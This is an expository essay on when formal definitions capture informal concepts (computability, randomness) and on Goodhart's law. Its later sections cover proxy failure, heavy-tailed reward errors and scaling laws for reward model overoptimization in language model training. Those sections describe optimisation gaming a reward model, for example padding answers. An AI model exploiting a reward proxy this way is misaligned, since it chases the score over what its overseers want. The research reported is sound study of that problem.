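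Even strong agreement between definitions is evidence only about what they were meant to define. The computer scientist Allen Newell thought it showed that no machine could compute more than a Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is a fallacy, because the definitions analyse what people can do by rote. One can imagine a machine that takes one second over its first step and half as long over each step after that as over the previous one. It would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds, and could determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which no Turing machine can do in every case. Such a machine may be physically impossible, but the agreement between definitions doesn't show that it is.

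### Squeezing a concept between two definitions

Kreisel also found a way, now known as a squeezing argument, to make agreement much stronger evidence. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces it to his 1967 paper on logical validity. Informally, an argument is valid if its form alone guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. "All whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air" is valid, and stays valid whatever terms replace "whales", "mammals" and "breathe air".

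First-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", has two standard formal definitions of a valid argument. In one, an argument is valid if its conclusion can be derived from its premises by a fixed list of rules. In the other, it is valid if it has no counterexample in any model, where a model is a set of objects with a meaning for each word in the argument.

Either definition might be wrong. The list of rules could be too short to derive every valid argument. There could also be too few models, because no set contains all sets, so no model represents an argument about absolutely all sets. An argument might then hold in every model but fail when it is about all sets. Kreisel's argument rules out both errors in three steps:

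1. If the rules derive an argument's conclusion, the argument is informally valid, because each rule plainly preserves truth.
2. If an argument is informally valid, it has no counterexample in any model, because a model is one of the things the argument could be about.
3. If an argument has no counterexample in any model, the rules derive its conclusion. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

Informal validity therefore lies between two formal definitions that coincide, so all three cover the same arguments. The conclusion is so strong because, given the first two steps, the rules can be wrong only by leaving out valid arguments, and the models only by letting in invalid ones. A shared mistake would have to lie in one of those steps. *the squeezing argument in frege* (2015) gives the general method, which is to find one exact condition clearly sufficient for the concept and another clearly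 necessary, then prove that they coincide.

The mathematician Timothy Chow objects in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016) that only the part about the formal definitions is mathematics, and that one still has to accept the links to the informal concept. He is right, but those links are much easier to accept than the claim that either definition is exactly correct. The logician Elliott Mendelson went further, calling the argument for the easy half of the Church–Turing thesis "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics", even though it involves an informal concept.

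*Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* raises a different problem, which is that the argument doesn't single out one informal notion of validity. Some people think the premises of a valid argument must be relevant to its conclusion. They will reject the first step, because the usual rules allow anything to follow from a contradiction. Many concepts are also too vague to squeeze. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, is interested in concepts that people explain only roughly but that seem to have exact boundaries. Turing compared "systematic method" to "vegetable", a word people ordinarily understand but have trouble applying to rhubarb, tomatoes or viruses.

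### Axioms for computation

Squeezing computability requires an exact condition that every effective method clearly meets. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith defends the view that one can informally prove Church's thesis, though he admits that few people agree. Dershowitz and Gurevich offer four axioms that could supply the condition:

1. An algorithm moves through a sequence of separate states, each of which determines the next.
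2. Each state is a collection of objects with operations on them, and it doesn't matter what the objects are called.
3. A fixed, finite description governs every step, so no step can involve an unlimited search.
4. At the start, only undeniably computable operations are available, such as basic arithmetic.

Dershowitz and Gurevich prove that every numerical function computed in this way is recursive. Turing had assumed that a one-dimensional tape could represent anything a person might write on a page. They don't need this assumption, because their states can contain graphs, lists or geometric drawings. Their fourth axiom rules out algorithms that start with an impossible operation, such as one that tells whether any given equation has a whole-number solution.

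Critics can object that the axioms leave out random, continuous and interactive processes. Dershowitz and Gurevich reply that Church was concerned with step-by-step methods that leave no room for choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more basic objection, that their theorem doesn't mention effective calculability and so isn't Church's thesis. To derive the thesis from the theorem, we have to accept that every effective method satisfies the axioms, which is another unproved thesis of the same kind. The theorem is still useful because, like Shannon's theorem about entropy, it gives anyone who disagrees with the result a short list of assumptions to reject.

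### Random sequences

Definitions of randomness agree too, but less convincingly. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that an endless sequence of coin tosses is random if the share of heads approaches a fixed value, here a half, and still does so among only the tosses picked out by a rule. The rule may use earlier tosses to decide whether to pick the next one. For example, if heads were more common after three tails in a row, a rule could pick only the tosses that follow three tails. The share of heads among them would stay above a half, so the sequence wouldn't be random.

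Von Mises didn't say exactly which rules to allow. If we allow all of them, some rule will happen to pick only the heads, so no sequence is random. Church suggested allowing only computable rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* gives the proof that random sequences then exist. Each rule rejects a set of sequences with probability zero. There are only as many computable rules as whole numbers, so the set they reject together also has probability zero.

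But Jean Ville had shown in 1939 that any such collection of rules accepts some sequences in which tails never take the lead. With a fair coin, the chance of this is about 8% over 100 tosses and 0.8% over 10,000, and it shrinks to zero as the tosses continue. A gambler who starts with £1 and stakes £1 on heads every time would never go broke on such a sequence and would make unlimited money, because the lead of heads must grow without limit. If it kept returning to some lowest value, the next toss would always be heads, and a rule could pick out those tosses and reject the sequence. The rules still accept sequences with a growing lead because they test only proportions, and a lead of 1,000 after a million tosses means that just 50.05% are heads.

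Per Martin-Löf solved the problem in 1966 by using statistical tests instead of selection rules. Suppose we suspect that tosses come in matching pairs. With a fair coin, the first pair matches with probability 1/2, the first two pairs both match with probability 1/4, and the first m pairs all match with probability 1/2^m. A sequence fails the test if it meets all of these increasingly unlikely conditions. Martin-Löf called a sequence random if it passes every test of this kind that a computer program can describe. This excludes Ville's sequences, because the chance that tails never take the lead in the first n tosses shrinks to zero as n grows, at a rate that a program can calculate.

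Two other definitions pick out the same sequences. Under the first, a sequence is random if no program that outputs one of its beginnings is more than a fixed amount shorter than that beginning. Under the second, a sequence is random if no betting strategy of a certain kind can win unlimited money by betting on it. Many researchers therefore accept the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis, which says that Martin-Löf's definition captures the intuitive concept of randomness, much as Turing's captures computability.

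### How independent are they?

The definition by short programs had to be changed before it agreed. Ordinary programs can shorten some beginnings of every sequence by as many digits as we like. Suppose a sequence begins with 1010, which is 10 in binary. We can write down just the next ten digits, and a program can count them and put 1010 back at the front. This saves four digits, and longer beginnings save more. To prevent this, the definition requires each program to mark its own end, so that its length can't carry extra information. The change is well justified, but a repaired definition is weaker evidence than one that agrees as it stands. The two definitions also weren't entirely independent. *Randomness* notes that Martin-Löf developed his while visiting Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, using ideas related to Kolmogorov's work on program length.

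The betting definition agrees only if it allows strategies that a gambler may be unable to follow. A program can give better and better lower estimates of the gambler's money, but may never be able to work out how much to bet. Requiring strategies that someone could follow gives a different concept, computable randomness. Claus-Peter Schnorr made a similar objection to Martin-Löf's tests, because one can't always compute how likely a sequence is to fail them. He required computable probabilities, which gives Schnorr randomness. *Randomness notions and reverse mathematics* (Nies and Shafer, 2018) states that every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but that neither statement holds in reverse.

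Schnorr randomness, like Martin-Löf randomness, can be defined by tests, betting or short programs, if each is suitably restricted. Agreement between the three approaches therefore can't show that Martin-Löf's choice of restrictions is the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still criticises Schnorr's version because it has no universal test, a single test that rules out every sequence the others rule out, and because it seems less robust than Martin-Löf's.

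The philosopher Christopher Porter rejects the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis and its rivals in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016). Many theorems hold "almost everywhere", meaning that the exceptions have a total probability of zero. Porter suggests judging a definition of randomness by whether it captures what is typical in this sense, rather than by whether it captures an intuitive concept. If we write heads as 1 and tails as 0, a sequence of tosses gives the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. We can then ask at which numbers a theorem holds for every function it covers that is computable in a suitable sense.

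| Theorem that holds almost everywhere | Numbers where it holds for every computable function |
|---|---|
| A function that never decreases has a definite slope | Computably random |
| A function whose rises and falls add up to a finite total has a definite slope | Martin-Löf random |
| A function's averages over smaller and smaller intervals around the number approach a limit | Schnorr random |

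*On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory* (2018) surveys many results of this kind. It finds that Schnorr randomness has especially strong connections with constructive and computable measure theory, even though it is much weaker than Martin-Löf randomness.

All three theorems hold for Martin-Löf random numbers, since these are also computably random and Schnorr random. But the theorems also hold for numbers that meet either of two stricter definitions on Nies and Shafer's list. If a definition were better because more theorems held for its numbers, both of these would be better than Martin-Löf's.

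## Why does optimisation pull a proxy away from its target?

One reader of Wentworth's essay on True Names objected that nobody can reduce the mutual information between two real signals to exactly zero. Wentworth, who sees Goodhart's law as a failure to generalise, replied that an approximate measure is safe to maximise as long as its error is small everywhere.

### When the proxy is nearly right everywhere

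This claim has a short proof. Write T for the target's value in a case and P for the proxy's, and suppose the two never differ by more than e. Let A be the case with the highest proxy value and B the case with the highest target value. Then

T(A) ≥ P(A) − e ≥ P(B) − e ≥ T(B) − 2e

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no case has a higher proxy value than A. A's target value is therefore at most 2e below the highest target value of any case. If an editor's marks are always within 3 points of an essay's real quality, the top-marked essay is within 6 points of the best one. The gap reaches 6 only if the best essay is marked 3 points too low and the chosen one 3 points too high, for example if essays worth 80 and 74 both get 77 and the editor picks the second.

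Whether the editor chooses from ten essays or ten million, if the chosen essay is 20 points worse than the best one, the mark for at least one of those two must be wrong by at least 10 points.

The proxy and the target may be in different units. Converting the proxy to another scale doesn't change which case ranks first, as long as higher values stay higher, so the bound applies if any such conversion brings the proxy close to the target. No such conversion brings correlation close to the number of bits leaked. Two independent signals have zero correlation and leak nothing, but the design that Wentworth's engineers produced also has zero correlation and leaks 1 bit. Any rule for converting correlation to bits must give both designs the same number, so it is wrong by at least half a bit for one of them.

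A proxy with a small average error can still fail when it is optimised. Suppose a proxy is perfect except in one case in a million, where it gives the top score to something worthless. Someone who picks a case at random will almost never encounter the error. But someone who draws a million cases and keeps the highest scorer has a 63% chance of drawing at least one worthless case and so choosing it.

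### Four mechanisms

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways optimisation can pull a proxy away from its target, which Manheim and Garrabrant later developed. The table uses his examples, all about height and basketball.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly due to error | A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is only 6 ft 3 |
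| Extremal | Extreme scores come from unusual cases | The tallest man on record, at 8 ft 11, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Raising the proxy leaves the target unchanged | Someone practises basketball in the hope of growing taller |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | A player lies about his height |

### Regressional: choosing the lucky ones

Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants and hires the one with the highest score. Ability, T, is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The test adds an independent error, E, with the same distribution, so the score is P = T + E.

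Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

To see how much of this is ability, note that T and E have the same distribution and are independent. If all we know is their sum, we have no reason to expect either to be larger than the other, so on average each makes up half:

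E[T | P] = P/2

The winner has an ability of about 2.3 and a test error of about 2.3 in their favour. Errors average zero across all applicants and have a typical size of 0.8, so the winner's error is almost three times the usual size. If the winner took a second test with a fresh error, their expected score would be only 2.3. The most able applicant has an ability of about 3.2 but usually doesn't come first.

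Testing more people still helps. With a million applicants, the winner's ability would be about 3.4 and the ablest applicant's about 4.9. However many people take the test, the employer gets about 71% (1/√2) of the best available ability. When ability and noise have different variances, the share of the winning score that reflects ability is the variance of ability (T) divided by the variance of scores (P), so a noisier test overstates the winner's ability more.

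Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because no inexact measure can avoid it. Garrabrant's original essay calls it by far the most benign, since the highest scorer is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests it is the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes" by estimating ability from the score and what one knows about the errors. This can change who is chosen if some applicants took a noisier test. Someone who scores 3 on a test with an error variance of 3 has an expected ability of 0.75, while someone who scores 2 on a test with an error variance of 0.5 has an expected ability of 1.33.

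Whether this should count as Goodhart's law is debatable. Goodhart described a regularity that collapses, but here each extra point of score still goes with an extra half point of ability, even among the top scorers. That depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that sufficiently heavy-tailed errors can make the correlation between score and ability negative among the top scores.

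### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

Extremal failure happens when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between proxy and target. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In one, the rule was always too simple, but nobody could tell from ordinary cases. Suppose x bags of fertiliser raise a field's yield by 10x − x² sacks of grain, and farmers have never tried more than one bag. Within that range, the rule "9 sacks per bag" is never wrong by more than a quarter of a sack. A farmer who followed this rule and used ten bags would expect 90 extra sacks and get none. The best choice is five bags, which gives 25 extra sacks.

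In the other kind, the rule holds in the familiar range but fails beyond it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so measured wind speed stops being a good guide to damage when the damage is worst.

Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example in which a strong correlation holds among almost all cases and still fails at the top. Take a proxy and a target that are both normally distributed with a variance of 1, and remove every case further than some fixed distance from the average. If the correlation is 0.8 and the distance is 5, the cut removes so few cases that the correlation hardly changes. But the proxy and the target now have to satisfy

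P² + T² ≤ 25

When the proxy is 3, the target averages about 2.4, as the correlation would suggest. The average target peaks at about 2.7 when the proxy is about 3.7, roughly the top score among several thousand cases. Beyond that point, the boundary matters more than the correlation. When the proxy is 4.5, the target can't exceed 2.2, and when the proxy is 5, the target has to be 0. Someone who had seen only a few hundred cases would have no reason to expect this decline.

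Garrabrant notes that removing the boundary eliminates extremal failure but not regressional failure. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal failure to extrapolation and regressional failure to interpolation, and adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it involves a sudden change. The employer in the earlier example could have worked out the winner's likely error from the test's record, but the farmer had no such record for ten bags of fertiliser.

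### Causal: raising the number by another route

A proxy and a target may rise together because one causes the other or because something else causes both. Changing the proxy directly may then leave the target unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score an AI system's answers. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Optimising for those scores then makes answers longer but no better.

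Garrabrant's test for causal failure is whether it goes away when one only chooses among existing cases. A proxy that is useless as an instruction can therefore be useful for choosing. For example, picking the longest of several answers already written should still favour the informative ones, but telling people to write longer answers invites padding.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe several ways optimisation can pull a proxy away from its target. In the simplest, a teacher changes the marks on a test without changing what the pupils know. In a less obvious case, two tests agree because pupils with good exam technique do well on both. If a teacher trains everyone in exam technique, all the scores may go up, but the remaining differences between pupils' scores are mainly due to other causes, so a pupil's score on one test predicts their score on the other less well. The training may have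 been worthwhile, but the score is now a poorer guide to what to do next.

Causal failure can also happen to people who understand the system perfectly at the start. A planner may know exactly how windy each part of a region is, but if they put a large number of windmills where the wind is strongest, the windmills will slow it down.

### Adversarial: someone else is optimising too

Adversarial failure involves another person or system with different aims. Garrabrant considers it the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. It can be subtle, as in a model by Manheim and Garrabrant in which an agent knows in advance which measure somebody else will use. Suppose a city will fund the building project with the highest forecast benefit. The consultant who draws up the shortlist can see errors in the forecasts that the city can't, and would gain from some projects and lose from others.

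| Project | Real benefit | Forecast error | Forecast | Consultant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +2 | 7 | +1 |
| B | 6 | +2 | 8 | −1 |
| C | 5 | −2 | 3 | +1 |
| D | 5 | −2 | 3 | −1 |

If the city saw all four projects, it would choose B. The consultant multiplies each project's error by the gain and shortlists the two with a positive product, A and D. The city then chooses A, so the consultant gains 1 instead of losing 1, and the public gets a benefit of 5 instead of 6. Nobody has altered a forecast, and the shortlist looks impartial because the consultant would gain from one project and lose the same amount from the other.

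The word "adversarial" describes who breaks the link between proxy and target, not how. The consultant exploits ordinary forecast errors, a student who pads an essay relies on a causal mistake, and a fraudster may look for extreme cases that nobody has checked. Garrabrant points out that extreme cases suit an adversary well because there are few of them, and a few cases are easier to control than all cases. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the mechanisms often occur together, so their categories are more useful for diagnosing a particular failure than for counting how often each kind happens.

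### Effort moves to what people measure

A proxy can also fail when it measures part of the target with perfect accuracy. Imagine a teacher who has ten hours a week to divide between arithmetic, which the school tests, and music, which it doesn't. Each subject is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour does the most good and each further hour adds less. The value of the week is

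√(hours of arithmetic) + √(hours of music)

| Hours of arithmetic | Hours of music | Value of arithmetic | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the school rewards only arithmetic, the teacher drops music and the total falls from 4.47 to 3.16, even though the arithmetic scores stay correct and keep improving. Moving the first three hours from music to arithmetic lowers the total by 0.23, and moving the last hour lowers it by 0.84, which is most of the loss. If the teacher had started with only one hour of arithmetic, rewarding the scores would have helped at first, so an early trial could have made the policy look successful.

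Economists have long studied this problem in employee pay. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a fixed salary may be better. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares specifying an AI system's objective to the economists' problem of designing incentives for someone whose actions one can't fully observe.

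Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove more general results in a model where a person cares about several attributes of the world but can tell a robot to increase only some of them. The attributes depend on shared, limited resources, so the robot can't keep raising them all. The paper shows that if the robot's changes eventually settle down, every attribute it wasn't told to increase ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of these were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute it was told to increase, and get a higher score, so its changes would not have settled down.

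One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and the system's value is the sum of all four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers have the system optimise only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point, whichever two the designers choose.

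Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss has no limit. Roughly, two conditions must hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh any gain elsewhere. The teacher's case fails the second condition, since the value of music can't fall below 0. But suppose each subject were worth the logarithm of its hours. An even split would be worth 3.2. Leaving a tenth of an hour for music would bring the total down to about 0, and the total would keep falling without limit as that time shrank to nothing. A logarithm suits something people can't do without, such as food, better than it suits music lessons. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell begin with King Midas, who starved after wishing for everything he touched to turn to gold.

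When the possible loss is limited, as with square roots, the result also depends on how much time the teacher was wasting beforehand. If the teacher had been spending two hours on each subject and wasting the other six, the week would have been worth 2.83, and ten hours of arithmetic would be an improvement even with no music. In this example, rewarding arithmetic alone does more good than harm if the teacher was using less than half the available time and dividing it equally. So when neglect can do only limited harm, a crude target may work well if people were doing very little, but badly if they were already working hard on things nobody measured. When the loss has no limit, spare time at the start only delays the loss, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove their result for any starting point.

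### The rats of Hanoi

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague and offered rat catchers a reward for each dead rat. The catchers brought in more and more rats, but the number underground seemed unaffected. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began to pay for tails instead, offering everyone in the city 1 cent each. Residents soon delivered thousands. But people also began to see live rats without tails, which catchers had perhaps released to breed. Some residents started farming rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

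In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2023), John, Caldwell and colleagues use the story to introduce a general account of "proxy failure". They argue that pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. First, the proxy has to have consequences, so that people, animals or habits with high scores do better than others. Second, the system has to be complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the target equally well. In Hanoi, people could get tails by killing rats or by farming them, and the bounty was the same either way.

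The officials had good reasons to use a proxy. Nobody could keep count of the rats in the sewers, and even a perfect count wouldn't have shown who had reduced their number. But a resident could bring a tail to an office and exchange it for a cent.

On this account, a proxy can diverge from its target without anyone trying to game it. Many addictive drugs interfere with dopamine, a chemical that John and colleagues describe as one of the brain's proxies for how valuable an action is. The brain then overvalues taking the drug and strengthens the habit, although the habit itself has no intentions. Similarly, if peahens choose mates by their tails, bigger tails can spread through the population without any peacock planning it.

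Optimisation pressure doesn't always make a proxy fail. If every teacher adds ten points to every mark, for example, the marks still rank the pupils in the same order. Some signals are hard to fake because they depend directly on the quality they indicate. Outside pressure on whoever uses the proxy can also limit the failure. A company that loses money while its staff meet all their performance targets will eventually go bankrupt, but a government office can continue for much longer.

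The account is so broad that it may rule out little. John and colleagues say that greater complexity makes it less likely that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the target, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this. *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024), their response to the replies, narrows the account by separating two kinds of failure. In a "closed" failure, a proxy gets worse because people optimise it, as in Hanoi. In an "open" failure, the proxy was poor for some other reason. A questionnaire that never measured anxiety well is an open failure, even if nobody has ever tried to get a high score on it. Relying more on a proxy tends to make a closed failure worse, but may help with an open one.

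Ullman and Bridgers replied that some gaming isn't caused by goals being hard to state. In their examples, a tenant whose landlord asks him to do some weeding pulls out three weeds and stops, and a child told to put the tablet down lays it on a table and keeps watching. Both understand the request and deliberately misinterpret it. People in Hanoi could presumably also tell that a bounty on tails was meant to reduce the number of rats. If this is the problem, adding conditions to the request just creates more loopholes. It may work better to appeal to what both sides already know by adding, say, "you know what I mean". Ullman and Bridgers point out that such an appeal wouldn't help with a machine that only optimises the formula it is given.

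Braganza and colleagues found this interesting but weren't sure it belongs in their theory, because they want a proxy to be a number, which connects their account to the mathematics of optimisation. The Hanoi case partly supports both sides. The breeders almost certainly knew what the officials wanted, so stating the goal more clearly would have changed little. But the officials paid for tails regardless of what the breeders understood, and appealing to shared understanding would have worked only if the officials could also have refused to pay for farmed rats.

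Fernández-Dols blames the goal instead. The French had built sewers in a tropical city, which gave rats an ideal home, and he sees the bounty as part of an impossible project to create a perfect France in Asia. He thinks the residents gamed the bounty as a way to keep everyone happy under demands nobody could meet, and not simply out of greed. He also thinks many institutions survive for centuries with goals as abstract as justice or safety because their proxies give people an illusion of success.

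Braganza and colleagues agree that some goals, including this one, are worth abandoning, but they think a proxy can still bring people closer to an ideal they will never fully reach. The Hanoi case supports them on this point. Perhaps no policy could have cleared the sewers of rats, which would explain why the bounty failed but not why the city ended up with more rats. Their number rose because the bounty made breeding rats profitable.

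## How much optimisation can a proxy bear?

When the errors in a hiring test follow a normal distribution, the top scorer among a million applicants is usually abler than the top scorer among a thousand, because very large errors are rare. If large errors are more common, choosing from more applicants can stop producing a better hire or even lead to a worse one.

### A test with heavy-tailed errors

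Suppose ability is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, as before, but a new test has errors that exceed x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. The chance that an applicant's ability exceeds 10 is about 10⁻²³, while the chance that the error exceeds 10 is 1 in 100. Almost every score above 10 is therefore due to error.

| Pass mark | Share of applicants who pass | Average ability of those who pass |
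|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

The average ability of those who pass is highest when the employer passes about a fifth of the applicants. If the employer raises the pass mark further, that average falls back towards 0, the average for all applicants. At a pass mark of 100, those who pass are about as able, on average, as applicants chosen at random.

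Two applicants with abilities of 3 and −3 illustrate why. If the pass mark is 4, they need errors above 1 and above 7 respectively, so the more able one is 49 times as likely to pass. If the pass mark is 100, they need errors above 97 and above 103, and the more able one is only 13% more likely to pass.

### Benign, weak and strong

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang classify such cases by how the proxy relates to the target among the top scorers as selection gets stricter. Under a "weak" Goodhart's law, the proxy stops being informative about the target, and further optimisation is useless. Under a "strong" one, the two become negatively correlated, and further optimisation does harm.

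In a weak case, the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error exceeds x with probability e^(−10x), which gives an average error of 0.1. Once the pass mark is above 1, raising it further reduces every candidate's chance of passing by the same factor, so the average target among those that pass stays at 0.9. If the error instead has a tail like 1/x³, the average target rises at first and then falls back towards 0.5, the average without selection.

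Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a "benign" regime, in which the correlation among top scorers fades to zero but the target keeps rising. The employer's original test is an example. People who pass a very high mark have nearly equal scores, so the small differences between them are a poor guide to who is ablest, but as a group they are still very able. The paper also uses "strong" more narrowly, for cases where the target falls to its minimum. The test with heavy-tailed errors is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by this one, because average ability falls no lower than that of a random applicant.

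Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the target. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay on the same kind of model, finds this implausible because people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which dependence makes strict selection harmful. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, but its tail is heaviest where the target is lowest. The highest scores then come mostly from cases where the target is very low, and the average target value among the selected cases falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

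Majka and El-Mhamdi consider two cases in which the target and the error are not independent. In the first, they are jointly normal, and the regime stays benign if the target varies more than the error. In the second, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to occur with small target values. Optimisation then drives the target down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a given large error then requires an even smaller target value. The harm from optimisation therefore depends on how the error is related to the target as well as on how heavy the error's tail is.

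### A large reward for a small change

Companies often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, hoping that the reward model is accurate near that starting point. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give an answer than the original model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

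Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can't be relied on when the reward has heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the error in the reward has the 1/x² tail from the hiring example. Then one answer in a million has an error above 1,000, and the average error of those answers is 2,000. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time has an average reward about 20 higher, with a divergence of only 0.08 nats.

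The same gain is possible with an even smaller divergence. Answers with an error above a million average 2 million, so giving them once in 100,000 times also adds 20 to the average reward, at a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Going further into the tail can produce any gain in reward with as small a divergence as one likes. By contrast, a normally distributed target can rise by at most √(2K) standard deviations at a divergence of K, or less than 0.02 standard deviations here. The proxy can therefore rise without limit while the target gains almost nothing.

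This result holds whether or not the error is independent of the target, but its reassuring counterpart requires independence. Kwa and colleagues show that relaxing the penalty makes the target rise without limit if the error and the target are independent, both have light tails, and the target has no upper limit.

They prove that such models exist, but not that training finds them. They think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case the target might rise too. Real answers also have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and the reward can't have an infinite tail. It could still behave as if it were heavy-tailed over the range that training explores.

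To see whether it does, they examined two open reward models. On 16,000 answers written by a language model, the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave rewards that looked roughly normal. Its rewards for random strings of text were harder to classify. They also searched for text that Starling would score highly. If a model gave the best text from this search in 1% of its answers, it would be 13 nats from the original model, but its average reward would be only about 0.026 higher. This is some evidence that the errors have light tails, but the tests measured the reward rather than the error itself, and later reward models may differ.

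### Measuring the peak and the fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the founding experiment on how far one can optimise a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored their answers.

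They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and one keeps the answer that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the divergence from the initial model, the following formulas fit the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

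The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps going up. The formulas imply that the gain in gold score is gone when d reaches twice its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then checked its predictions for n up to 60,000. The predictions were accurate, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where it has an infinite slope.

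Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data could bear more optimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point, so no single number of nats can serve as a safe limit for every method.

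Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to the mechanisms that Garrabrant distinguished. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy, so regressional failure of that kind can't explain the fall. They attribute most of it to extremal failure, which happens when optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They didn't expect the models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

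The gold standard was a model, so the experiment measured only the gap between two reward models. Labellers may also prefer answers that merely look good, and a gold model trained on their choices learns to score those answers highly. The gold score would then keep rising as the answers got worse by the standard people care about. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

### What later experiments add

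Some newer methods train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when the gold score is replaced by the share of comparisons the model wins, with GPT-4 as the judge. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well, so the peak and fall seem more general than either formula.

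Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fill a gap in the original study, which found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts and compared 300 pairs of answers to each, for a total of up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

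√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the divergence. This accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

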